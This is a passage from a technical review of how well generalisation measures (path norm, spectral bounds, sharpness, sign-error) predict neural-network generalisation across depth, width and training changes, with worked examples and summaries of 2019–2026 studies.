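where wⱼ contains the incoming weights of hidden unit j, aⱼ is its outgoing weight and φ is the activation function. Replace each hidden unit with k copies that have the same incoming weights, and divide the outgoing weights by k. Together, the copies of unit j contribute k × (aⱼ/k) × φ(wⱼ·x), which is what the single unit contributed before. The output is therefore the same for every input, and so are the error, the loss and both gaps.

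There are k copies of every incoming weight, so the sum of their squares grows by a factor of k. There are also k times as many outgoing weights, but each square is k² times smaller, so the sum of their squares shrinks by a factor of k. These changes cancel in the product of the two layers' Frobenius norms, and the product of their spectral norms is also unchanged.

They do not cancel in the path norm. Each route from an input to the output becomes k routes, and the product of squared weights along each one shrinks by a factor of k². The sum over routes therefore shrinks by a factor of k, and the path norm, which is the square root of that sum, by √k.

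For sharpness, the relevant quantity is the trace of the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian that uses only first derivatives of the network's output. With a single output, the trace is the training-set average of

c × (sum of squared derivatives of f with respect to the weights)

where c is the curvature of the loss with respect to the output. Splitting does not change the output, so c stays the same.

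The derivative with respect to an outgoing weight is φ(wⱼ·x). It is the same for each of the k copies, so this part of the trace, T_out, grows by a factor of k. The derivative with respect to the incoming weights is aⱼφ′(wⱼ·x)x, which is k times smaller for each copy. The squares are k² times smaller and there are k times as many, so this part, T_in, shrinks by a factor of k. After splitting,

trace = k × T_out + T_in/k

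In a two-layer ReLU network, this is also the trace of the Hessian because the output is linear in each individual weight, except at points where a unit switches on or off.

The table gives an example with one ReLU unit with incoming weights 3 and 4 and outgoing weight 2. The input is (1, 1), c is 1 and k is 4.

| Quantity | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of weights | × k | 3 | 12 |
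| Sum of squared incoming weights | × k | 25 | 100 |
| Sum of squared outgoing weights | ÷ k | 4 | 1 |
| Product of the layers' Frobenius norms | None | 10 | 10 |
| Path norm | ÷ √k | 10 | 5 |
| Trace, outgoing weights | × k | 49 | 196 |
| Trace, incoming weights | ÷ k | 8 | 2 |
| Total trace | Depends on both parts | 57 | 198 |
| Trace per weight | Depends on both parts | 19 | 16.5 |

The two networks compute the same function, but two reasonable definitions of sharpness give opposite rankings. If small random noise has a fixed size per weight, the expected rise in loss is proportional to the total trace, and the wider network looks about 3.5 times as sharp. If the total length of the noise is fixed instead, the expected rise is proportional to the trace per weight, and the wider network looks 13% flatter.

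The growth in the trace also depends on how the split distributes scale between the incoming and outgoing weights. In a ReLU network, dividing both by √k again leaves the function unchanged, and the trace and the sum of all squared weights stay the same. The path norm still falls by a factor of √k, because moving scale between layers cannot affect it.

Some bounds correct for this. Neyshabur and colleagues' path-norm bound multiplies the squared path norm by the number of hidden units, which exactly cancels the effect of splitting. Their spectral-norm bound contains the same factor, but the product of spectral norms needs no such correction, so splitting increases this bound by a factor of k. They say it is unclear whether the spectral-norm bound needs to depend on size in this way.

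Empirical studies often leave such factors out. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* defines the path norm without one. The derivation shows that a difference in path norm or trace between networks of different widths may reflect no difference in what they compute. It does not predict either measure for a wide network from ordinary training, because such a network is not a split copy of a narrow one. If wider networks generalise better, the uncorrected path norm can appear to predict generalisation simply because it tends to fall with width.

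### Depth and width in the 2019 grid

Jiang and colleagues report ψ separately for depth and width, where ψ is the average τ among networks that differ only in that setting. The table also shows how much information each measure gives about the ranking of the gaps before and after depth is known.

| Measure | ψ for depth | ψ for width | Information, nothing known | Information, depth known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
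| Parameter count | −0.909 | −0.171 | 0.020 | 0.004 |
| Spectral bound | −0.908 | −0.240 | 0.219 | 0.081 |
| Path norm | 0.934 | 0.178 | 0.103 | 0.032 |
| Worst-case sharpness | 0.816 | 0.185 | 0.119 | 0.066 |
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.824 | 0.269 | 0.174 | 0.142 |
| Gradient noise at the end of training | 0.141 | 0.230 | 0.071 | 0.093 |
| Oracle, 2 points of noise | 0.717 | 0.360 | 0.413 | 0.361 |

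Parameter count always rises with depth, so parameter count's ψ of −0.909 for depth means that the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 95% of pairs. The wider network had the smaller gap in about 59%. Larger networks therefore tended to generalise better in this grid, and classical capacity measures rank them in the wrong order.

For depth, the spectral bound and parameter count have almost the same ψ. This would be expected if the bound rose with nearly every added layer, as it does in random networks. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the largest singular values may not be enough to capture a network's capacity. They also find that most of the bound's information comes from depth. Knowing depth alone cuts that information by 63%, while knowing any other single setting leaves it above 0.20.

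A measure equal to 1 divided by the number of layers would have a ψ for depth of 0.909. The path norm scores only slightly higher, at 0.934, and both kinds of sharpness score lower than 0.909. For width, any measure that always falls as width grows would score 0.171, barely below the path norm's 0.178. The path norm's scores for depth and width in this grid therefore give little evidence that it captures anything about the trained weights beyond their number and arrangement.

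The last two columns support this reading. The path norm loses 69% of its information once depth is known, and worst-case sharpness loses 45%. Magnitude-aware sharpness loses only 18%, close to the oracle's 13%, and gradient noise becomes more informative. Most of the predictive power of these last two measures must come from something other than depth.

Parameter count is strongly related to the gap when only depth changes, but its overall τ is −0.175. This is probably because the count varies more with width, which has little effect on the gap. The count grows 16-fold from the narrowest to the widest networks, but only about sixfold from the shallowest to the deepest. The VC-based measure also multiplies by depth, which gives depth more influence, and its τ is −0.251.

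### When width hardly changes the gap

*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* compared networks with 200 to 400 channels and two to six blocks, using ten random seeds per setting. Of 4,000 width comparisons, only 328 (8.2%) showed differences in generalisation large enough to pass the paper's noise filter. The paper attributes this to all the networks having far more weights than they needed. Among the 328 remaining comparisons, every measure failed almost completely for at least one change of width.

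The filter is strict, however. It keeps a pair of networks only if a worst-case statistical bound guarantees with at least 50% probability that the test set ranks them correctly. With 10,000 test images, their test errors must differ by about 2 percentage points. The ordinary sampling error of the difference between two networks with 10% test error is only about 0.4 points. The result therefore shows that doubling the width rarely changed the error by 2 points or more, but smaller real effects could be common.

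The outcomes of many width comparisons in other studies may therefore be close to random. Jiang and colleagues used a wider range of widths but did not filter out noise, and in their experiments width affected the generalisation gap much less than depth did. In such comparisons, a low score for width is weak evidence against a measure, and a score slightly above zero is weak evidence for it.

The two studies also disagree about depth. Several measures had a ψ above 0.8 for depth in the 2019 grid, but on CIFAR-10 in the 2020 study none did much better than chance on average. Most of the 2019 networks used dropout, while none of the 2020 networks did. One PAC-Bayes measure accurately predicted the effect of going from three blocks to four but failed completely from four to five. Almost all of its failures were on CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly.

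A measure that simply rises or falls with the number of layers could produce this pattern if the gap shrank at one step and grew at the next. The high scores in the 2019 grid may therefore depend on deeper networks there nearly always having smaller gaps.

### A width sweep with double descent

Tan and colleagues varied width over a much larger range to test fractal dimension, which measures how the weights' path fills space late in training. They trained a five-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-100 at many widths, with three seeds each and without batch normalisation. As width increased, test accuracy rose, fell and then rose again. This pattern is called double descent, and it often appears around the size at which a network can only just fit its training data.

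The accuracy gap did not follow the same pattern. Over the range that included the dip in test accuracy, it changed in one direction only. Invented numbers show how this is possible:

| Width | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very narrow | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Narrow | 60% | 40% | 20 points |
| Medium | 95% | 36% | 59 points |
| Wide | 100% | 39% | 61 points |

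Test accuracy goes up, down and up again, but training accuracy climbs enough to widen the gap at every step.

Tan and colleagues found that the Euclidean version of fractal dimension showed a double descent like that of test accuracy. It therefore did not track the generalisation gap, which is the quantity its theory concerns, but it might have looked successful if test accuracy had been their only target. The loss-based version tracked neither test accuracy nor the gap, and it varied greatly between seeds near the dip.

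They suggest that the dimension may reflect how networks converge near the critical width. This is plausible because the measure is computed from weight updates late in training, when the weights of networks that can barely fit the data may still be changing in unusual ways. The experiment used only one architecture and three seeds per width, so it does not establish that explanation, but it does show that a measure can behave well when learning rate varies and still behave badly when width varies.

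### Comparisons between architectures

Architectures differ in more than width and depth, so a measure that works for all of them would be especially useful. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* claims that its measure of relative flatness in the last layer does this. For each example, the measure multiplies together the squared size of the classifier's weights, the squared size of the features they act on, and a term for the uncertainty of the prediction. Higher values mean a sharper minimum.

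This measure passes the splitting test for the last layer. Copying each feature k times and dividing its outgoing weights by k leaves the predictions unchanged. It multiplies the squared size of the features by k and divides that of the weights by k, so their product stays the same. The number of features alone therefore does not make the measure differ between architectures.

The empirical results are more mixed. The paper reports these correlations between the measure and the generalisation gap for networks trained on CIFAR-10:

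| Architecture | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.580 | 0.762 |
| DenseNet-121 | 0.491 | 0.443 |
| VGG-16 | 0.076 | 0.118 |

In VGG-16, the Pearson correlation between flatness and the generalisation gap was 0.076, so flatness explained only 0.6% of the variance in the gap. The paper nevertheless describes the positive correlations as consistent and takes them as evidence that the measure captures a fundamental property.

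The samples may also be too small to show that the measure works for one architecture and not the other. The grid for VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 has four learning rates, three batch sizes and two optimisers. If each combination was trained once, there were 24 networks per architecture, and the 95% intervals for the correlation run from about −0.34 to 0.47 for VGG-16 and from 0.11 to 0.75 for DenseNet-121. The VGG-16 networks also formed separate clusters for the two optimisers, so the choice of optimiser could be affecting the correlation.

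The paper computes every correlation within a single architecture, so it never compares, for example, a VGG-16 with a DenseNet-121. Its results can show that a measure is useful for choosing a learning rate in several architectures, but not whether the measure would rank those two networks correctly. Pooling the architectures could even reverse the correlation, as in Simpson's paradox.

### Parameter count as a baseline

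Research on neural architecture search, the automatic design of networks, offers much evidence on whether sophisticated scores predict accuracy better than network size does. Training a candidate network takes a lot of computation, so researchers have developed training-free scores, which they compute from an untrained network in seconds to predict its accuracy after training. These are not generalisation measures in the strict sense, because they describe the network before training and predict accuracy rather than overfitting. But many use the same quantities as generalisation measures, including weight norms, gradients and activation patterns.

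*ZAPS* (Touayouch, Najem and Benjelloun, 2026) lists the rank correlations of 13 scores with accuracy on NAS-Bench-201. This benchmark contains the CIFAR-10 accuracies of 15,625 small architectures, which differ in the operations on six connections within a repeated unit.

| Type of score | Spearman correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Parameter count, number of operations, weight norm, synflow | 0.68 to 0.73 |
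| Five scores based mostly on activations | −0.27 to 0.78 |
| Four scores based on gradients | 0.51 to 0.60 |

All four gradient scores did worse than counting parameters, and the best activation score did only slightly better. Parameter count and the number of arithmetic operations have a correlation of 0.996, so they are practically the same baseline. *CoRA-NAS* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that Synflow, which passes a signal through the weights without using any data, behaves much like a smoothed parameter count.

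Earlier studies had reached similar conclusions. *Revisiting Training-free NAS Metrics* (2022) found that recent scores worked much like parameter count but were unnecessarily complicated. The scores performed much worse where parameter count was uninformative, which suggests that much of their performance elsewhere came from their correlation with network size. *Robustifying and Boosting Training-Free Neural Architecture Search* (2024) compared scores across several vision tasks and found that none was consistently the best.

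The 2026 evidence still favours the baseline of parameter count. In *CoRA-NAS*, Yang, Wang and colleagues used a common protocol to test training-free scores on collections of architectures that vary mainly in wiring and on collections that vary only in width. They conclude that no single score reliably beats parameter count or the number of operations on both. Scores that reflect size do well when width varies and poorly when wiring varies, and scores that reflect structure do the opposite. They also retested ZiCo, a gradient score whose developers had reported that it consistently beat parameter count. Its correlation averaged 0.79 on NAS-Bench-201, but it did not beat parameter count when only width varied.

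Their own combination of five scores, including parameter count, did not beat parameter count alone on the width-only collection either. It beat parameter count only after they added information from the first epochs of training for about 6% of the architectures, which took roughly 1% of the compute of full training. Its correlation was then 0.894, still within noise of the best scores that mainly reflect size.

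More parameters usually mean higher accuracy here, the opposite of what classical theory predicts. Tests of a generalisation measure should therefore use parameter count as a baseline, in whichever direction predicts better. Showing that a measure outperforms a VC bound is not enough, because the same bound with its sign reversed may also outperform the original.

### Three ways of dealing with size

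Researchers can normalise a measure by size, compare networks only within one architecture, or require the measure to work across sizes.

Normalising keeps all the networks in one comparison, but some obvious choices of factor fail. Dividing each layer's squared Frobenius norm by its squared spectral norm gives n/4 in the random layer, which still grows with width, from 48 at width 192 to 192 at width 768. Another of the 2020 study's measures replaces the product of squared spectral norms with their geometric mean times the number of layers. In random layers this gives about 24 for six layers and 96 for 24 layers. It grows much more slowly than the product, but a rank correlation depends only on order, so the measure still ranks every deeper network as more complex. Leaving out the multiplication by depth would remove the trend.

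A normalising factor that is correct for random weights may be wrong after training, and a factor in a theorem may appear only because the proof was loose. Normalising can also remove a real effect. If larger networks generalise better because training finds simpler functions for them, a factor fitted to cancel the trend with size would hide this. Researchers should choose the factor before seeing the results, because otherwise they could pick whichever plausible one gives the highest correlation.

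Alternatively, Neyshabur and colleagues compare networks of the same architecture trained on real and random labels, so factors that depend only on size cancel. One could similarly divide a network's measure by that of a network of the same size trained on random labels. This uses trained weights as the reference instead of a formula, but it requires training extra networks, and the result is no longer a property of one network and its data.

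Comparing networks within one architecture needs no factor. The 2019 grid would split into nine groups, one for each combination of width and depth, with up to 243 networks each. Neyshabur and colleagues give a theoretical reason for comparing this way, writing that complexity is meaningful only relative to a specific class of functions, such as one architecture or network size. The approach suits a researcher who has fixed the architecture and wants to compare training settings.

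Comparing networks separately at each size cannot explain why larger networks often generalise better. The same paper lists this as one of the main facts a good measure should account for, and states that the measure should fall as hidden units are added. Separate comparisons are hard to reconcile with this requirement unless the theory specifies how to put different sizes on a common scale. They also contain fewer networks and a narrower range of generalisation gaps, so their correlations are noisier.

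Requiring success across sizes is the most demanding option. It rules out measures that would work well for choosing a learning rate, and it needs a range of sizes over which generalisation really changes. A range of 200 to 400 channels was too narrow for most comparisons in the 2020 study. A wider range takes more compute to train and also strengthens the arithmetic trends, so a measure can pass for the wrong reason, as the path norm may have done with depth.

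Any such test should therefore include parameter count, the number of layers and their reciprocals as baselines. A measure that does no better than these baselines across networks of different sizes could still be informative if it correctly ranks networks of equal size, which the baselines cannot do.

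## Judging a measure by its worst failures

A measure can have a good average score even if it always fails for one kind of change, such as adding layers. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues object to averaging for this reason (*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*). They treat each measure as the prediction of a theory, and argue that a theory is only "as strong as its weakest part". Suppose a theory is meant to explain generalisation across a range of depths and learning rates. If it reliably predicts the wrong direction for one change within that range, it is missing something, however many other changes it gets right.

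A theory of generalisation should be precise while depending on as few details as possible. VC dimension ignores almost everything about training, and it wrongly predicts the effects of width and depth. An error estimate from a test set is precise, but it depends on every detail of the trained network and doesn't explain why the network generalises. A useful theory lies between these extremes and doesn't have to work everywhere. Researchers should therefore specify the family of settings it is meant to cover and require it to work throughout that family, an approach statisticians call distributional robustness.

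### Environments and sign-error

An environment is a comparison between two hyperparameter settings that differ in a single value, such as three blocks of layers and four. Researchers train several networks with each setting, using different random seeds, and pair every network from one setting with every network from the other. The sign-error is the average over these pairs of

½ × [1 − sign(G′ − G) × sign(C′ − C)]

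Here G and C are the generalisation gap and the measure for the first network, and G′ and C′ are those for the second. The sign is 1 for a positive number, −1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. A pair therefore counts as 0 if the measure and the gap change in the same direction, 1 if they change in opposite directions, and ½ if the two networks tie on either. Guessing at random gives an average sign-error of 0.5.

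The robust sign-error is the highest sign-error in the whole family of environments F:

robust sign-error = max over e in F of sign-error(e)

Averaging the sign-errors instead of taking their maximum gives a score equivalent to Ψ, except in how it weights the comparisons. An average sign-error of s corresponds to a Ψ of 1 − 2s.

The following invented results for ten environments show how the two summaries can disagree.

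| Environments | Sign-error of measure A | Sign-error of measure B |
|---|---|---|
| Four changes of training-set size | 0 in each | 0.3 in each |
| Three changes of learning rate | 0 in each | 0.3 in each |
| Two to three blocks, three to four blocks | 0 in each | 0.3 in each |
| Four to five blocks | 1 | 0.3 |
| **Average** | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| **Maximum** | 1 | 0.3 |

Measure A is right in nine environments out of ten, and its average corresponds to a Ψ of 0.8, compared with 0.4 for B. But A has the worst possible robust sign-error. Someone choosing between learning rates should still use A. Someone trying to explain generalisation needs to find out what happens between four and five blocks, because there is a problem there that can't be seen from A's average.

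### The experiment and its noise filter

Dziugaite and colleagues trained networks similar to those in the 2019 grid, with every combination of these settings:

| Setting | Values |
|---|---|
| Learning rate | Five, from 0.001 to 0.01 |
| Depth | 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6 blocks of three convolutional layers |
| Width | 200, 250, 300, 350 or 400 channels |
| Training-set size | 6,250, 12,500, 25,000 or 50,000 images |
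| Dataset | CIFAR-10 or SVHN |

The researchers trained 10,000 networks, using ten seeds for each of the 1,000 combinations. They used gradient descent with momentum, without weight decay or data augmentation, and stopped training at a cross-entropy of 0.01. They excluded about 300 networks that missed the training targets and computed 24 measures for the rest.

Each environment has 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of networks, which makes about 1.6 million comparisons for each measure. This total counts every pair of settings in both orders, so about 800,000 comparisons are distinct.

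Many of these pairs have almost the same test error, and the finite test set may rank them wrongly. Each pair therefore has a weight of

max(0, (1 − 2e^(−td²/2))² − 0.5)

where t is the number of test images and d is the difference between the two test errors. The squared term is a lower limit on the probability that the test set ranks the two networks correctly. With 10,000 test images, it is 0.53 for a difference of 2 percentage points and 0.96 for 3 points. The weights are then 0.03 and 0.46, so the second pair counts about 14 times as much as the first. Pairs that differ by less than about 2 points have no weight.

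An environment also needs enough usable pairs, as measured by the effective sample size. This is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 20 pairs have equal weights and the other 80 have zero weight, the effective sample size is 20. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded environments with an effective sample size below 12, which removed most of the width comparisons.

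### What failed and where

All 24 measures had a robust sign-error of 1. Each had at least one remaining environment in which it predicted the wrong direction for every pair that counted.

Changes in training-set size were the easiest to predict. Generalisation usually improves with more data, and most measures fell as they should. This is partly because the study divided every measure by the number of training images before taking a square root. Going from 6,250 to 50,000 images therefore lowers a measure unless the quantity being divided grows at least eightfold. The measure based on parameter count always falls, because the number of parameters does not depend on the data.

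Some measures failed even with this advantage. The product of the layers' Frobenius norms sometimes grew faster than the number of images, mostly in networks with two blocks and 200 channels. Nagarajan and Kolter reported the same problem in 2019 after an analysis designed to look for it, but here the search for the worst environments found it automatically.

The effect of changing depth was much harder to predict. Many measures failed in most depth environments, so their poor scores did not come from one unusual comparison. A few PAC-Bayes measures did better for some changes of depth. On SVHN alone, the path norm correctly predicted the effect of every change of depth. All the measures still had a robust sign-error of 1 on SVHN because of other changes, but many now failed in only a small share of environments.

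Norm-based measures did better than the others for learning rate. This is surprising because, in the 2019 grid, the spectral bound usually changed in the wrong direction when the learning rate changed. The two studies used very different learning rates. With momentum, the 2019 values ran from 0.01 to 0.1, so the two ranges overlap only at 0.01.

More recent results also give little reason to expect norms to generally predict the generalisation gap when the learning rate varies. Nakai and colleagues averaged correlations with the ordinary CIFAR-10 gap over three architectures. When only the learning rate changed, the correlation was −0.17 for the product of spectral norms and −0.37 for the weights' distance from their starting values. The inverse margin did better, at 0.36. However, the networks were trained for 100 epochs each, so differences in training loss may have affected these correlations.

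### Why the averages differ from those of 2019

The 2019 and 2020 studies disagree about some measures even on average. Dziugaite and colleagues give several reasons. They combined CIFAR-10 and SVHN, while Jiang and colleagues analysed each dataset separately. When the datasets are combined, a measure that predicts the effect of depth on only one of them gets a middling score. Dziugaite and colleagues also removed noisy comparisons and used different training settings.

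The weighting of hyperparameters probably matters too. In the 2019 study, Ψ weights each hyperparameter equally. The 2020 average weights each remaining environment equally, so width has little influence after the filter has removed most of its environments. Training-set size, which did not vary in 2019, also contributes to the 2020 average.

Judging a measure by its worst failures can favour very simple measures. One reviewer of *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* noted that parameter count had the best average in the submitted version. Parameter count does not change with the learning rate, but because it is divided by the number of training images, it correctly predicts the effect of training-set size.

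Some results held in both studies. The path norm and the sharpness-based PAC-Bayes measures did relatively well on average, and the spectral measures did badly.

### What a support vector machine shows about causes

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine to show that the best explanation of generalisation can depend on the situation. This classifier labels an input x by the sign of w·x, where w is a list of weights. Training finds the w with the smallest norm for which y(w·x) is at least 1 on every training example, where y is the correct label, 1 or −1. The norm of this w predicts the classifier's error without causing it.

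VC theory is enough to explain why a linear classifier generalises when there are many more examples than input features. With 20 features and 10,000 examples, a linear classifier is unlikely to fit the data by luck. The theory is not useful for a classifier with a million features, even if that classifier makes equally few mistakes.

A bound based on the norm can still apply. Suppose that no input is longer than ρ, and that some weights w* satisfy the margin condition on all data, including new examples. The trained weights cannot have a larger norm than w*, because they have the smallest norm that satisfies the condition on the training set. The resulting error bound grows with ρ‖w*‖, shrinks with the number of training examples, and does not depend on the number of features.

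An example with one feature shows why the norm is smaller when the classes are further apart. If the positive examples start at 2 and the negative ones at −2, the smallest weight that gives every example a margin of at least 1 is 0.5. If they start at 0.1 and −0.1, it is 10.

Since w* is usually unknown, one can write a similar bound using the norm of the trained weights. Rescaling the weights after training changes this norm but not the predictions, so the norm is not a cause of the error.

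A robust test is more flexible than a demand for causal measures, because the result depends on the chosen family of environments. The norm may pass if every classifier in the family comes straight from the training rule, but it fails if the family includes classifiers that someone has rescaled. If the family included every possible intervention, a measure could pass only if its relationship with generalisation were close to causal.

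### How much should one bad environment count?

The robust sign-error cannot rank the 24 measures, because all of them scored 1. A measure that gave every network the same value would contain no information but would still score better, at 0.5, because every pair would be tied.

One reviewer of *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* saw no formal reason to prefer the worst case to the average, and after reading the reply still called the method only "poetically justified". The worst case makes sense for testing a claim that a measure explains generalisation throughout some range, because one reliable reversal contradicts it. It makes less sense for someone who will use the measure on many ordinary networks and can accept a few mistakes. A reversal also doesn't refute a theorem that sets an upper limit on error, because the limit can rise while the error falls, as long as the error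 stays below it.

Chance can also produce a complete failure. Dziugaite and colleagues repeated the analysis without the noise filter and found that many average sign-errors rose, but the maximum values stayed at 1. Since these values were just as high with the filter, noise in the test set is unlikely to explain them. But a few unusual networks still could, because the filter does not protect against them.

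Suppose that two of the ten networks with one setting have test errors 3 points above all the others, which are nearly equal. Only the 20 pairs that these two form with the networks from the other setting pass the filter, so the effective sample size is 20 and the environment stays in the analysis. If the measure is too low for these two networks, the sign-error is 1. The 100 pairs come from only 20 networks, and two of those networks decide the result. Requiring a minimum number of distinct networks would be a better safeguard than counting pairs.

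The robust sign-error also depends on the number of environments, because adding one can raise the maximum but never lower it. Suppose a measure has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing completely in each environment, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one such failure is 1% with ten environments, 63% with 1,000 and almost 100% with 8,000. Robust sign-errors are therefore not comparable between studies with different numbers of environments.

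Another reviewer raised the related problem that the result depends on how finely the researchers divide each hyperparameter. With only two widths, for instance, the scores might be quite different. The researchers answered that a different set of environments implies a different scope for the theory, so the conclusion should change. This is convincing if the new set covers a wider range of widths, but less so if it only adds intermediate values, because the score can then get worse even though the scope is the same.

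The maximum sign-error also depends on how environments are grouped. In one appendix, Dziugaite and colleagues combined all the comparisons that involved the same change, such as going from two to three blocks, whatever the other settings were. The maximum sign-errors of magnitude-aware sharpness and of the path norm divided by the margin were then much lower than 1, because successes in other settings outweighed the failures.

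Besides the maximum, the paper reports the 90th percentile of sign-error, which is the value that a measure stays at or below in 90% of environments. This keeps one unusual environment from determining the whole assessment. However, the remaining 10% may have nothing in common, in which case readers cannot use the percentile to decide when to trust the measure.

Smaller families of environments are more informative. On SVHN, Dziugaite and colleagues examined a PAC-Bayes measure that combines sharpness with the size of the weights. When depth varied, its sign-error exceeded 0.01 in only ten environments, all with 350 or 400 channels, learning rates of 0.001 or 0.0016, and 6,250 training images. When width varied, its 16 failures all involved two-block networks, higher learning rates and fewer than 50,000 images.

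These patterns suggest where the theory behind the measure goes wrong, but they could be coincidences, since the researchers found them by searching the results. Before restricting a theory to the settings where it worked, researchers should check the restriction on newly trained networks.

A third reviewer considered the method extremely close to the conditional information score of Jiang and colleagues, because both look for an extreme value. But the information score averages over the values of the known hyperparameters before taking the minimum, so successes at other depths can hide a failure between four and five blocks.

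### Predicting the size of the gap

Sign-error checks only the direction of a change. In an appendix, Dziugaite and colleagues also tested whether measures could predict the size of the gap. They used the formula

predicted gap = a × measure + b

and chose one a and one b for all the networks, with a at least zero. Each environment now consists of the ten networks with one hyperparameter setting, which gives 1,000 environments. The researchers chose a and b to make the mean squared error in the worst environment as small as possible.

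The baseline sets a to zero and predicts the same gap for every network. If the gaps in different environments ranged from 10% to 50%, the best constant would be 30%, with a worst error of 20 percentage points.

Many measures beat the baseline, and the path norm and the sharpness-based PAC-Bayes measures were among the best. Most measures had similar average errors, but their worst errors differed more, which supports looking at the worst environments.

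This baseline is easy to beat, though, because a can be set to zero, so the best fit cannot do worse than the baseline on the same networks. Every measure also includes the number of training images, which has a large effect on the gap. A fairer baseline would use that number too, and a stronger test would choose a and b on some environments and calculate the errors on others.

When Dziugaite and colleagues combined networks into larger environments, the average and worst errors moved closer together, but the ranking of the measures stayed much the same.

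### Later uses

Researchers have since used sign-error in several studies, often without making the maximum the main result.

Vakanski and Xian (2021), in *Evaluation of Complexity Measures for Deep Learning Generalization in Medical Image Analysis*, tested 25 measures on networks that classify breast tumours in ultrasound images as benign or malignant. They varied only the depth, from two to eight blocks, and trained 20 networks at each depth. In their first experiment, where they trained the networks until training error reached 1%, many measures again had a maximum sign-error of 1. Magnitude-aware sharpness did best overall, and measures based on Frobenius norms did worst. Some spectral measures were fairly robust, unlike in the earlier studies.

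The test set had only about 715 images. The threshold from the 2020 study would exclude pairs of networks that differed by less than about 7 percentage points, so smaller effects of depth could not affect the result. The robust analysis also covered only this experiment. In another experiment, which used a smaller dataset, regularisation and early stopping, the τ between magnitude-aware sharpness and the gap was −0.37, compared with 0.49 in the first. The shallowest networks there underfitted their training data and therefore had small gaps. When test error replaced the gap as the target, τ was 0.38.

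*Weight Expansion* (2022) reports only the average sign-error, for VGG and AlexNet networks on CIFAR-10. Its best new measure scored 0.38 on VGG and 0.32 on AlexNet, while most of the existing measures in the paper scored close to 0.5 or worse. These scores correspond to Ψ values of about 0.25 and 0.35. Without the maximum or the full distribution, a reader cannot tell whether the measure is slightly unreliable everywhere or fails completely for some changes.

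*A practical generalization metric for deep networks benchmarking* (2024) applies 23 measures to pretrained models of different sizes. It calculates each measure's sign-error, which is how often the measure and the models' observed generalisation change in opposite directions as size changes. Pretrained models usually differ in more than size, so a high sign-error here is harder to trace to one cause than in the original design.

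The 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues is closest to the original method. It uses the same weighting for noise and reports the average, 90th percentile and maximum for each measure, with five seeds per setting. For the Network-in-Network models tested on corrupted images, many measures had average sign-errors close to 0.5 or higher when the learning rate changed. A wider range of measures did better when weight decay changed, including some based on sharpness and calibration. A measure with a good overall Ψ could therefore be useless for choosing a learning rate.

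All these tests check only whether a measure moves in the right direction when generalisation changes. Zhang and Louis point out this limitation in the 2019 and 2020 comparisons, and propose also checking how much a measure moves when performance barely changes.

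## Changing the measure while accuracy stays the same

A measure that captures why networks generalise should stay about the same when a change to a network does not affect its performance. Researchers can test this exactly by altering the weights without changing any of the network's outputs. They can also alter the training procedure and compare networks with nearly equal test errors, or train networks towards a chosen value of the measure and see whether accuracy changes too.

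### Rescaling the layers

The network f(x) = v × ReLU(wx) has two weights. When both are 1, it exactly fits a single training example with input 1 and target 1. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, because the two factors cancel, but it changes the curvature of the loss. When the loss is half the squared error and the error is zero, the trace of the Hessian is the sum of the squared derivatives of the output with respect to the two weights, which here is v² + w².

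| Network | w | v | Output at x = 1 | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Rescaled | 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 100.01 |

The rescaled network looks 50 times as sharp, although it computes the same function. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues proved in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that rescaling can make the trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian arbitrarily large at any minimum of a ReLU network where the Hessian is not zero. In deeper networks, rescaling can make many eigenvalues large at once. It can therefore turn any flat network that generalises well into a sharp one that generalises equally well.

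Worst-case sharpness has the same problem. With w = 0.01 and v = 100, a perturbation of length 0.01 can set w to zero, which raises the loss from 0 to 0.5. In the original network, a perturbation of the same length raises the loss by only about 0.0001.

An older definition uses the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays low. In the example, the loss is at most 0.005 wherever the product wv is between 0.9 and 1.1. These weights form a strip that gets narrower as w grows but never ends. Its area is 0.2 × ln 10 ≈ 0.46 between w = 1 and w = 10, and the same for each further tenfold increase in w, so the total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues show that the volume is infinite at every minimum of a ReLU network with non-zero layers, so it cannot be used to rank these networks.

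Curvature also depends on how the weights are expressed (the parametrisation). If a weight w is written as 10u and training adjusts u, the curvature in that direction is 100 times larger. Dinh and colleagues conclude that flatness has no clear link to generalisation unless one first specifies the parametrisation.

These proofs show that misleading networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Sharpness can still correlate with generalisation if gradient descent from random weights usually gives the layers similar relative scales. Even then, part of the difference in sharpness between two networks may come from the arbitrary scale of their weights.

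One fix is to multiply each second derivative by the square of its weight before adding them up. In the example, this gives w²v² + v²w², which is 2 for both networks. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early response to the problem. Cheng and colleagues use an adaptive Hessian, which accounts for the size of the weights, for all their sharpness measures. Such corrections deal with rescaling, but a corrected measure can still change for other reasons that have little to do with performance.

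### Small changes to training

Zhang and Louis look for such reasons in their position paper (revised February 2026). They call a measure fragile if small changes to training that barely affect performance can greatly change its value or reverse its trend. They start with the path norm because it is a strong candidate and already accounts for rescaling between layers.

ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, was trained with three procedures on between 100 and 50,000 images from FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing). As the training set grew, test error fell similarly under all three procedures, but the path norm did not.

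| Optimiser | Learning rate | Path norm | Change as images are added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam | 0.01 | Near 0.1 | Goes both up and down |
| Adam | 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 | Falls about 10,000-fold |

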